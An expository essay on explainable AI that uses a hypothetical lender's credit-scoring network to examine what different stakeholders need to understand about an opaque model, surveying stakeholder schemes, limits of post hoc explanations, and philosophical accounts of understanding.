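# What it means for a stakeholder to understand an AI model, and how that should set the goals of explainable AI

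## Opaque models, explanations, and the goal of understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that produces accounts of models whose workings people cannot follow directly. An account may be, for example, a list of the inputs that counted most, a small decision tree, or a set of similar past cases. Researchers mostly define the field by its aim. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, collects several definitions that amount to making AI systems understandable to people. None of those definitions covers what it takes for a person to understand an AI system. The philosopher Andrés Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argued that the field lacks a well-defined goal until someone specifies what such understanding requires.

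### Why a large model is opaque

A model here means a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. Its developers choose the function's general form, and training sets its parameters, a large set of numbers within the function. During training, a program runs the function on examples with known answers, measures the error, adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. In a neural network, most parameters are weights on the connections between simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the weighted signals from the previous layer, applies a nonlinear function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer.

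A hypothetical lender has trained a neural network on its past loans to approve or refuse applicants based on their applications and credit files. The network approves 80% of applicants. Four people have a stake in it: a refused applicant, the loan officer who has to tell her, the developer who built the network, and a regulator who has to judge whether the lender treats applicants lawfully. The network is the target model, the one somebody is trying to understand. Each of its outputs is a decision, a term Páez uses broadly for anything a model produces, including predictions and classifications.

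The developer can open a file and read every parameter, but she learns almost nothing from them about how the model works. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls such a network transparent only in a "numerically trivial" sense, because the weights are open to inspection but nobody can survey them. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) adds that the mathematics is fully explicit but generally has no intelligible reading in terms of what the network is about, in this case borrowers and debts. A model is opaque to a given person if she cannot follow its workings, even if she can read every parameter. People also call an opaque model a black box, because they can see its inputs and outputs but not why it produces those outputs.

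Besides their size, neural networks are hard to understand because their inputs interact. In a simple linear credit-scoring model, one late payment might lower every applicant's score by 30 points, so a person can study late payments separately from the other inputs. In a network, the effect of a late payment depends on all the other inputs. It could get someone with a two-year credit history rejected but make no difference to someone with a twenty-year one. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez gives this as a reason why seeing all the weights would not show how the inputs bear on the output. He also claims that nobody can even verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different parameter settings would give equivalent models. That seems too strong. If many settings are equivalent, the training data do not single one out, but the developer can still print the one the lender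 uses.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers also still lack an understanding of how a network's weights evolve during training. *Apriori Knowledge* finds nothing mysterious in how people train networks, which is fair as a description of the training procedure. A regulator who wants to know where a bias came from might care about how the weights evolved, but the applicant probably does not.

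How opaque a model is also depends on who is looking. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. The refused applicant faces all three. The developer faces only the third, as would a regulator with the power to demand the file and the money to hire engineers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so a model's type alone does not determine how opaque it is.

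### Kinds of explanation

Lipton also drew the distinction that much of the later literature took over, between transparency and post hoc explanation. A model is transparent to a person who grasps how the model itself works, and Lipton lists several things this could mean:

- Simulatability: she could take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning she can put into words.
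- Algorithmic transparency: she understands the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a unique solution.

(The last term is a trap. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), following the philosopher Kathleen Creel, uses "algorithmic transparency" for knowledge of the rules that a trained network has learned, which is a different thing.)

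A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model, or of one of its decisions, produced by a separate method. It can be useful without revealing how the model works. Lenders can choose a more interpretable model instead. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression, which is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, and according to Lipton it cited interpretability as a reason. The invented lender chose a large network, so its stakeholders have to rely on post hoc explanations.

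Explanations also differ in scope. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe a local explanation as giving the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, and a global explanation as giving the patterns that hold across the model. They suggest that people need local explanations when they want a decision justified, and global ones when they are looking for bias or doing science. On that view, the refused applicant needs a local explanation, while the regulator needs a global one.

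An explanation's scope is separate from a model's transparency, though authors sometimes conflate the two. Páez associates post hoc methods with understanding a decision and transparency with understanding the model, so he classifies simplified imitations of a model as a form of transparency. But such an imitation is built separately, after the model is trained, so it is less confusing to call it a post hoc explanation, which may be global or local.

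Most methods belong to one of five families:

- Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it counted. LIME, a well-known method from 2016, gets its numbers by varying the inputs around one case, recording how the output changes, and fitting a small linear model to the results.
- A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision, such as $3,000 less debt.
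- Explanation by example presents the past cases that lie closest to the present one in the network's own internal representation, much as a doctor might cite case studies.
- An approximation model is a simpler model, often a short decision tree or rule list, that a developer trains to imitate the target model so that people can reason with the imitation.
- Analysis of a network's internals looks at the hidden units themselves; in an early case that Lipton describes, researchers altered images so as to excite chosen units and saw dog faces appear in them, probably because the training images included so many animals.

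These categories overlap. LIME's linear fit, for example, is an approximation model for a small neighbourhood of cases. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) judged in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that the vast majority of XAI work at the time consisted of building some kind of simplified approximation.

### The missing goal

Suppose the lender runs several of these methods on the refused application. The attribution shows that the applicant's debt ratio counted most, and the counterfactual shows that she would have been approved with $3,000 less debt. The lender also gets five similar past applications, all of which ended in default, and a decision tree that matches the network's decisions on most applicants and puts her on a branch marked "refuse". Each of these explanations could be accurate, though limited. Which should the lender give her?

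It depends on what she is supposed to be able to do afterwards. If she wants to reapply, the counterfactual is probably the most useful explanation available. If she wants to contest the refusal, she may need to know whether the network treats people like her differently from others, and a figure of $3,000 doesn't help with that. It doesn't help the regulator either, who has to consider thousands of decisions.

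For a long time the field had no agreed way even to ask this question. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He found that their motives varied just as much. Some authors wanted trust, while others wanted clues about causes in the world, confidence that a model would hold up in new conditions, information for a human decision-maker, or fairness. He thought that in each case people cared about something that a score for predictive accuracy leaves out. Even a single motive could be unclear. If trust just means confidence that a model predicts well, then good test results supply it and an explanation adds nothing.

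A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim described two habits in how researchers evaluated interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few inputs, and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both habits rely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought human judgement was a reasonable first check, but it doesn't establish whether a model that uses few inputs is easier to understand than one that uses few typical cases, or whether every application calls for the same kind of interpretability.

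The confusion continued after those two papers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) found the literature hard to follow even for specialists, and said that review papers had failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a model that people can interpret. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems, reported no consensus on whether understanding an AI system requires true explanations.

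### Páez's proposal

Páez proposes first defining what it means for a person to understand a model or a decision, and then judging explanations by whether they produce that understanding in the stakeholder who needs it. This reverses the order of a typical project, which builds a method, calls its output an explanation, and hopes it will help somebody understand the model better.

Páez doesn't think explainable AI should borrow one of philosophers' many theories of scientific explanation, mainly because those theories require an explanation to be true. He thinks nobody can meet that condition for an opaque network. If the goal is understanding, the form of the explanation matters much less. His example is a subway map, which distorts distances and misplaces tunnels but gets the lines, stations and intersections right. Passengers understand the subway system better with it than they would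 with an accurate survey.

The proposal also changes what is being tested. The lender's decision tree can't be judged on its own, because it might work for the developer but fail for the loan officer, who has no training in machine learning and perhaps two minutes before the next appointment. Páez cites an earlier complaint by Miller and colleagues that AI researchers build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. He also noticed how little anyone had measured. In a large 2018 survey of methods for explaining black boxes, none of the methods' developers had run real experiments on how long people take to understand the result.

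One objection to Páez's proposal is that it swaps one vague word for another. The 2023 manifesto lists the lack of clarity about what understanding is as an obstacle in its own right. The swap helps only if we can tell whether a person understands, and on that point the 2019 paper mostly calls for more psychology. *Axe the X in XAI* ties understanding to success in using a system, which includes correctly working out what would have happened if things had been different, and the loan officer's answers to such questions can at least be checked.

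Páez makes three further claims, and someone could accept the proposal while rejecting all of them. First, he thinks an account of a model can produce understanding without being entirely true. Second, he thinks approximation models are the best way to understand an opaque model, and are necessary for understanding its individual decisions. Third, he thinks XAI should aim for more than functional understanding, which means knowing what a model is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs, but not how it works inside.

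Critics dispute each claim. On truth, Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, report that the philosopher Juan Durán compares typical post hoc models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which accounted for the planets' apparent backward motion but gave no genuine understanding of it. On approximation models, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would have the lender replace the network with a model that people can read, leaving nothing to approximate. The 2023 manifesto suggests that functional understanding might be sufficient for most users in many cases. It could well be sufficient for an applicant who only wants to know how much debt to pay off before she reapplies.

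## Naming who has to understand what

The first step in setting a goal for an explanation is to name who has to understand, why they need to, and what they have to understand. The last of these is easy to overlook. A loan officer might need to understand the lender's model, a single refusal, or why some borrowers default, and a good explanation of the model could still tell her nothing about why borrowers default.

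XAI researchers have often not specified who needs to understand what. Miller and colleagues complain that AI researchers build explanations for themselves, and there is some evidence for this. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, observe that many methods have no named user and so end up clearest to the people who built them. Methods aimed at a "layperson" tend to produce simpler pictures, but experiments have often found that they don't help people in practice. Suresh and colleagues also cite research on organisations that said they wanted to give users insight into their systems, but where only the developers used the tools. According to Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, only a minority of papers on explanation methods evaluate the methods they propose.

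### Schemes for sorting stakeholders

Langer and colleagues started from what people want from an AI system. They sorted stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, deployers (the people who decide to put a system to work) and regulators. They then reviewed more than 100 publications and listed 29 things that at least one of these classes wants, from usability to accountability. Most of the publications merely claimed that explanations would help. When a publication did not make clear who wanted something, Langer and colleagues chose the class themselves, mostly by common sense. The list is therefore a good checklist but weak evidence of what loan officers or applicants want.

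Langer and colleagues also distinguish between a system having a property and a person being able to tell whether it does, which is more useful for setting a goal. A regulator wants the lender's network to be fair, and she also wants to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can help her find out, but making an unfair network fair requires changing it. Langer and colleagues also treat understanding as a step between the explanation and what the stakeholder wants. When an explanation fails, the lender can therefore check whether the loan officer didn't understand it, or understood it but found it no help with her job.

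Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from people's roles instead, and ties each role to a kind of question. The questions come from David Marr's account of how to explain a brain or any other system that processes information:

- What does the system do? The answer gives the output for each combination of inputs.
- Why does it do that? The answer names a regularity in the world that the system's behaviour tracks, such as a link between low income and missed payments.
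- How does it do it? The answer describes the steps between input and output.
- Where does it do it? The answer locates those steps in the hardware.

Zednik applies these questions to a system that assesses loan risk. A bank teller who types in applications needs to know only what the system does, such as which format it requires for a date of birth. A colleague who decides on the loan must be able to interpret an output of 0.794 as a fairly high financial risk, which Zednik treats as a question of why. Applicants and regulators also ask why. An applicant wants to know which facts about her affected the result, while a regulator wants to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk.

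The stakeholders who need to ask "how" and "where" are mostly developers. Zednik imagines that the system has formed an internal category something like "foolhardy" and puts an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme into it. Finding that category would help a developer who wanted to change the system's behaviour.

The hypothetical loan officer doesn't fit this scheme well. Her role is to enter applications and read out results, which implies that she needs to know only what the network does, but a refused applicant will ask her why they were refused.

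Suresh and colleagues object to inferring people's needs from their roles or level of expertise. They describe what a person knows separately from what she is trying to do. Her knowledge can be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (being able to use the tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can be about machine learning, the field that the data come from, or the wider social setting. The applicant would be a novice on a simple scale of technical expertise, but she knows more than anyone about her own finances and might be the one who notices somebody else's missed payment in her credit file.

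Suresh and colleagues arrange stakeholders' needs in a hierarchy. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding and trust. The middle level has seven objectives, such as debugging a model, complying with regulations, justifying an action or contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging how reliable a prediction is or detecting discriminatory behaviour. One task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination would help the applicant contest her refusal and help the regulator check compliance, although the two might need the evidence in different forms. Suresh and colleagues also think a complete explanation of a loan decision should cover the model, its data and how the data came to look as they do, for instance through redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, or through the trouble that ex-offenders have in finding work.

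For the four people in the credit example, the schemes give roughly these starting points:

| | What she wants (Langer and colleagues) | What she asks (Zednik) | A likely objective, and what she knows (Suresh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Fair and ethical treatment | Why the network refused her | Contest the refusal or decide what to do next; knows her own circumstances |
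| Loan officer | A usable system that she trusts to the right degree | What goes in and what comes out; also why, if the decision is hers | Justify the refusal to the applicant; knows lending |
| Developer | To verify that the network works as intended, and to improve it | How the network gets from input to output, and sometimes where | Debug and improve the network; knows machine-learning theory and tools |
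| Regulator | A trustworthy system, and somebody accountable for its mistakes | Why the network decides as it does, and whether it discriminates | Check compliance; knows the law and perhaps the history of lending |

The objectives in the last column are only likely ones, because Suresh and colleagues deliberately don't assign objectives to roles. The example leaves out some people whom the schemes cover. One is the executive who chose the network and wants the staff to accept it. Others are past borrowers, whom Zednik counts as stakeholders because their personal data was used to train the network.

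The approach of Suresh and colleagues seems the most useful for setting a goal, because it is easier to tell when an explanation has failed to help an officer justify a refusal than when it has failed to deliver "trust". The approach also takes the most work, and somebody still has to choose among the objectives.

### What stakeholders ask about

All of these schemes come mainly from the research literature. Studies of stakeholders have found that people want to understand the input data as well as the model, a need the schemes give little attention to. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed several such studies from 2020 to 2024 in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. Stakeholders wanted to know how an input relates to the outcome, how it was measured, and what values it can take. In one of these studies, from 2023, users cared more about understanding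 the inputs than about understanding the model's internals.

Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses someone a loan because her "income" and "character" were too low. She knows what income is, but she may have no idea what "character" means here or who measured it. A feature attribution or a counterfactual wouldn't help, since it would use the same word.

They then developed two questionnaires, with 1,440 participants, on which people rate how well they understand a given input. They hope developers will train models on inputs that the intended audience finds clear. But the ratings measure only how well people think they understand. An applicant might feel sure she understands "length of credit history" without knowing whether it runs from her oldest account or her newest.

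Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, describe a hospital project that supports the same conclusion. The developers of a tool for detecting sepsis found that clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how it had been validated, and which decisions it was meant to support. The clinicians were not interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless.

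### Explainable to whom, and for what

Nyrup and Robinson define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose, so no one can say whether a model is explainable without specifying both. They call a model or decision explainable, by a given explainer to a given audience, to the extent that the explainer can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences it needs for the purpose at hand.

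This conclusion rests on two ideas from the philosophy of science. The first is that an explanation is an act of communication meant to produce understanding in an audience. The second is that understanding something means being able to draw the relevant inferences about it, and which inferences are relevant depends on the purpose. A man who says he understands his fridge may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks down, he says he doesn't understand it. He knows as much about the fridge as he did before, but his purpose is now to repair it.

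This gives the lender a procedure. The lender first identifies who the audience is and why they need an explanation, then what they must be able to infer, then what information would let them infer it, and finally who should supply that information. To contest her refusal, for example, the applicant must be able to infer how the network would have treated other people with similar finances. The loan officer probably can't tell her that, so the lender would have to find another explainer, perhaps the developer.

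The purpose comes from whoever claims or disputes that the model is explainable, and the audience need not have chosen it. The lender might call its network explainable to applicants because they can find out how to get approved, while a consumer group calls it unexplainable because they can't find out whether it treated them fairly. Both could be right. They disagree about what applicants should be able to do, and Nyrup and Robinson think it better to argue about that openly than to disguise it as a dispute about the meaning of "explainable". Langer and colleagues likewise allow that some of what stakeholders want may be unjustified, such as an explanation of a low score on a recruitment test that would help candidates game the test.

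An obvious worry about this view is that anything could count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept a fairly extreme case, in which a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma and the relatives believe in astrology. If the explanation's only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about what happened, an account of the patient's stars would be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson reply that coherence is hardly ever the only purpose, and that giving relatives nothing but a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. The reply seems adequate, but their definition alone won't rule out a soothing falsehood. If the lender's purpose is for refused applicants to leave quietly, such a falsehood might serve it very well, and a critic would have to object to the purpose itself.

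A simple model can still be hard to explain. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the simple rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule means nothing to anyone. If they show the turn-off onto a main road leading to the junction, a traffic engineer can see why the rule works and can guess that roadworks might break it. If they show a car park in another part of the city, she knows what they depict but not why it should matter. The rule is equally simple in all three cases, but only in the second can she connect it with what she knows about traffic.

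Their main case is a real medical model that Song and colleagues built to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury would recover within twelve months. It uses brain scan measurements and a few clinical details to produce a score on a 23-point scale and a yes-or-no prediction. It was right 88% of the time on validation data that included patients from a hospital in another city. Eight patients regained consciousness although doctors had scored them below 7, the threshold under which a family may legally withdraw life support. The model predicted recovery for seven of them.

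Song and colleagues called their model interpretable, with good reason. It is a linear function of only nine inputs that neuroscientists already work with, such as activity in known brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson judged the model for three purposes.

They found the model highly explainable for further research, since neuroscientists can easily pick out the correlations it relies on and compare them with earlier findings.

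The model is not fully explainable, however, for a physician who has to decide whether to use it at a new hospital, with a different population, before anyone has tested it there. She has to work out whether the same correlations will hold. One of the model's most important inputs is activity in the default mode network, a set of connected brain areas. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and Alzheimer's disease can all affect the network's normal level of activity, and neuroscientists don't know whether such differences would disrupt the model's predictions.

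The same is true for physicians who have to combine its predictions with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme linked to recovery. One patient scores 18 on the model and tests negative for the enzyme, and another scores 13 and tests positive. Which patient should be treated first depends partly on whether the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model already measures. If it does, the blood test adds little. Nyrup and Robinson add that some of the judgement needed here probably comes only with practice.

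The model in this case was already about as transparent as a model can be. Song and colleagues had in effect followed Rudin's advice to build a model that people can read, but the physicians lacked knowledge of the brain.

### The model and the world

The physicians needed two things, which *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) calls model understanding and phenomenon understanding. Model understanding means understanding how a model maps inputs to outputs and what it has learned. Phenomenon understanding means understanding what the model is about, such as brains or borrowers. Computer scientists mostly want to understand the model, while researchers in other sciences often use a model to understand the phenomenon.

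In 2022 the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that opacity doesn't necessarily prevent people from understanding the world through a model. According to Oh's summary of her argument, "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, limits their understanding. People can ask how the model works, how a phenomenon could come about, or how it actually does. To get from a possible explanation to the actual one, they need scientific evidence about causes in the world, which they can't get by studying the model more closely.

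Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, later compared machine-learning models with one that is not opaque at all, Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model from 1971. People in the model move only to have a certain share of neighbours like themselves, and the board ends up segregated. But on a common reading, the model shows only how segregation could arise, not why any actual city is segregated, because it isn't part of a larger theory that researchers have confirmed. Sullivan thinks most machine-learning models in science are in the same position.

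The consciousness model supports Sullivan's point, since it is easy to read but physicians still have to guess about new patients. She acknowledges that other philosophers, including Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, doubt that people can understand a phenomenon through an opaque model. Opacity is an obstacle at one stage, because people have to find out which features a model relies on before they can look for evidence about those features. Sullivan relies on interpretability methods to identify them.

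### When the model is reliable and the explanation faithful

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough, even together, to show a phenomenon's causal, mechanistic or counterfactual structure. They also argue that making the model more reliable or the explanation more faithful doesn't help.

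They write *f* for the true function that relates the features of a case to its outcome. Training produces a model, *h\**, that approximates *f*. A post hoc method *E* takes the model and produces an explanation, *g\** = *E*(*h\**), that approximates the model. In the resulting chain, *f* ← *h\** ← *g\**, each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. In the credit example, *f* relates borrowers' circumstances to whether they repay, *h\** is the network, and *g\** might be an attribution that ranks length of credit history first.

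The argument then goes as follows:

1. To check whether the model is reliable, researchers compare its predictions with actual outcomes. If it passes, they have reason to treat its predictions as evidence about outcomes.
2. To check whether the explanation is faithful, they compare it with the model. If it passes, they have a correct description of what the model relies on.
3. Neither check takes the structure of the phenomenon as an input. Two models could therefore pass both checks equally well when only one of them works in the way that the phenomenon does.
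4. So passing both checks can't show that a feature in the explanation is part of the phenomenon's structure. Researchers have to bring in something else, such as independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

Oh and Jin support step 3 with cases in which the model agrees with the phenomenon more and more widely. In a 2021 study, DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays and did well on held-out data. Attribution maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right on an X-ray. Those markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The maps did not show that the markers were less medically relevant than cloudy patches in the lungs. To see that,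 researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

New data exposed that mistake, but they wouldn't expose every such mistake. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A network that relies on posture would then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, and researchers couldn't tell them apart from validation results. A sick patient who lay as healthy patients do would reveal the difference, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone in the same way, and either would require them to already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

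Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every input. Its internal workings could still differ from the phenomenon's, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Even if the workings happened to match, a scientist who relied on the model would be right about the phenomenon's structure only by luck, since she would have had the same grounds for her belief if they differed.

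Oh and Jin grant that if we allow only models that respect known causal relations, a faithful explanation can describe the world. But that knowledge still comes from outside the model, because the modeller put it in when choosing the design.

The imagined example of a perfect model seems to support a slightly weaker claim than the one they make. If "every input" includes values set by experiment, a model that is right on all of them also correctly predicts how the outcome responds to changes in the inputs. That is at least part of what they mean by counterfactual organisation, so only the mechanism linking inputs to outcome remains unknown. Their practical conclusion still holds, because no lender has such a model.

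Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of a reliable model can suggest a scientific hypothesis, although researchers need some prior theory or a way of testing it before they can treat it even as a serious candidate. They also say that a scientist with a faithful attribution wouldn't normally publish a claim about mechanism on that basis alone, but would read up on the feature and run further tests. Their warning therefore matters most for people who don't have that habit or the time for it.

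A loan officer might have a network that predicts well and an accurate attribution that identifies a short credit history as the main reason the network refused an applicant. She can tell the applicant that reason. But if she adds that short credit histories cause people to default, she is making a claim about borrowers that neither the network's track record nor the attribution supports. People with short histories may more often have unsteady jobs and miss payments because of those jobs.

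The lender's records may not show which of the two explanations is right, because telling them apart requires data on borrowers with short histories and steady jobs. If the lender has usually refused people with short histories, it has few such borrowers and doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a random selection of applicants whom the network would refuse, then check whether those with short histories and steady jobs default more than other people with steady jobs. This test wouldn't rule out every other cause.

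What a stakeholder needs to understand depends on their purpose. An applicant who wants to be approved next time needs to understand only the network. If it counts short credit histories against people, waiting may help her whether or not short histories cause default. The regulator needs to know that the network relies on credit history and also who has short histories, since they may be mostly recent immigrants. But if the lender pays for a scheme to lengthen young people's credit histories in the hope of reducing defaults, the scheme will work only if short histories do cause default.

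## Choosing an account of understanding

Even if the lender knows who has to understand its network and why, it still has to decide what would count as understanding it. Philosophers disagree about this. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* lists the questions that have largely set the research agenda, including whether understanding is just a form of knowledge and whether it requires some kind of know-how.

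Three accounts matter most for explainable AI. On the explanation-based account, people understand something when they have a correct explanation of it or know its causes. On the objectual account, they understand a system when they grasp how its parts depend on one another. On the ability account, they understand something when they have certain abilities, above all the ability to say what would have happened if conditions had been different.

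Philosophers also distinguish understanding-why, which concerns one particular event such as a single refusal, from objectual understanding, which concerns a whole system or subject.

### Knowing the explanation

Wesley Salmon held that understanding results from our ability to construct scientific explanations, and Michael Strevens holds that there is no scientific understanding without explanation. Kareem Khalifa makes the strongest claim that Páez reports, which is that a theory of how people come to know explanations already covers everything philosophers need to say about scientific understanding.

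The best argument for this account is that it gives an objective standard, because an explanation can be compared with the facts. People can feel that they understand something when they don't. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite an experiment in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain everyday objects and found that they systematically overestimated how well they understood them. The standard is also easy for a stakeholder to meet. The refused applicant would only need to know the true reason for her refusal.

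Páez uses global warming to argue that this is too little. Suppose a man knows only that greenhouse gases cause most of the warming, because he has often heard it on television. He knows why the Earth is warming, but he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. The philosopher Henk de Regt gives a nearly identical example, in which a student explains the warming with "because of the increase of CO2" and can say no more. De Regt thinks that to understand it, she would also need a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

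Defenders of the explanation-based account can reply that the man doesn't know enough. Paulina Sliwa replies this way to a similar case, in which a father knows how a fire started in his house and his young daughter knows only what he told her. Sliwa says the father understands the fire better because he knows more about why it happened. Amber Riaz suggests that someone who fully understands has "hyper-knowledge", which includes knowing why things would have gone differently in slightly different situations. These replies seem adequate, because the global-warming example shows that knowing one cause isn't enough, but not that knowing more causes and mechanisms would also fall short.

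Alison Hills gives a harder case for them. Someone could learn from a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, and still be unable to draw the connection on their own.

The account runs into another difficulty with large networks. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity never makes anything unexplainable, because a very long explanation is still an explanation. For them, an explanation of one output could list the network's architecture, all its weights and the input values, from which the output follows. They adapted this form of explanation from Carl Hempel, who explained events by deducing them from general laws. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects that weights are facts about one particular network, not general laws.

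Even if Erasmus and his co-authors are right, their explanation wouldn't help anyone understand a refusal. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) points out that the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which is too complex for people to understand. The lender's developer has that description in a file but doesn't understand every refusal, so having a correct explanation isn't enough. A defender could reply that nobody *knows* an explanation too long to take in. But then the developer needs a shorter one, and philosophers dispute whether a shorter one can still be true.

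### Grasping how the parts fit together

Jonathan Kvanvig observes that a person can know many unrelated facts but understands only when she has pieced them together. Linda Zagzebski describes understanding as grasping how parts relate to other parts and perhaps to the whole. Stephen Grimm holds that what we understand is a system whose parts depend on one another, such as the New York subway. John Greco calls objectual understanding knowledge of a system of dependence relations, so describing understanding as a grasp of how parts relate doesn't by itself settle whether it is more than knowledge.

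The main attraction of the objectual account is that it covers people who understand something they can't put into words. Páez takes an example from Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability). Someone watching an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, could come to understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, even if she couldn't state an explanation. A defender of the explanation-based account would have to say that she has an explanation but can't give it.

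The objectual account requires more of the lender's stakeholders, who have to see how the inputs work together. In the invented network, for instance, how much a late payment counts depends on the length of the applicant's credit history. A stakeholder who knows only that late payments count against applicants doesn't understand how these two inputs work together.

Oh and Jin use a definition from Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz in which understanding comes in degrees, so a person can have some without seeing everything, and the connections they see can be merely logical or probabilistic. A loan officer who has noticed that the network usually gives little weight to late payments by people with long histories would therefore have some objectual understanding of it, even if she doesn't know why it does this.

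The word "grasp" is the weak point. Páez reports that philosophers still don't agree on what grasping involves, and a lender can't check whether an applicant has grasped something until it knows what grasping it would enable her to do.

### Being able to answer new questions

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to infer what would have happened if things had been different, what would happen if somebody changed certain things, and how to bring about a desired change. De Regt also treats understanding as a skill, which scientists show by choosing the right simplifications when they model something complicated.

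De Regt adds that the standard depends on the period and the discipline. In the seventeenth century, scientists generally thought that mechanics made sense only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After Newton's theory of gravitation succeeded, action at a distance became the paradigm of an intelligible explanation.

Ylikoski gives what is probably the best argument for the ability account. He says we judge whether someone understands by whether she can perform to a certain standard, not by guessing at the representations inside her head. We judge even her mental picture by her performance. This suits a lender, which can't see an applicant's mental picture but can ask her questions. To show that she understands, she would have to answer some that nobody had already answered for her.

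Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also requires reliable predictions but adds a condition on where they come from. He defines "systematic understanding" of some property of a system as having an internal model that tracks real regularities in the system, is connected to it by stable principles, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it describes the data more briefly than a full list would and supports predictions clearly better than chance. Freeborn asks whether neural networks understand the things they model, but he intends the definition to apply to people too.

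Suppose one loan officer has memorised the outcomes of 500 old applications, while a colleague has worked out a few rules that fit them. On Freeborn's definition, only the colleague understands the network to any degree, even if both give the right answer for every old case. On Ylikoski's view, the lender would have to find a case that the two officers answer differently. Both views probably lead to the same practical advice, which is to ask the officers about applications that neither has seen.

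### Whether understanding is know-how

Because abilities are important to understanding, many philosophers have inferred that it is a kind of know-how. Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, thinks this inference confuses two kinds of ability.

Her main example is a version of the fire case. A man comes home to a burning house, and the fire marshal tells him that a box of old nine-volt batteries sparked. He knows a little about such batteries because he once felt a jolt when he put his tongue on one, so he sees how the fire started and how he could have prevented it. He tells his daughter only that old batteries caught fire. She knows the cause but can't explain how batteries start a fire or apply what she knows to a new case. Many philosophers would say that her father has know-how she lacks.

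Sullivan replies that ordinary knowledge also depends on abilities. A man who sees that a traffic light is red knows its colour because his eyesight is reliable, whereas someone who guesses correctly doesn't know it. But she doesn't think this makes the man's knowledge a form of know-how. She distinguishes cognitive abilities like his from practical ones, such as making a vase on a potter's wheel. She argues that the abilities involved in understanding, including constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, are cognitive.

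She shows only that appealing to abilities doesn't prove that understanding is more than knowing that certain things are true. Understanding could still be more than that.

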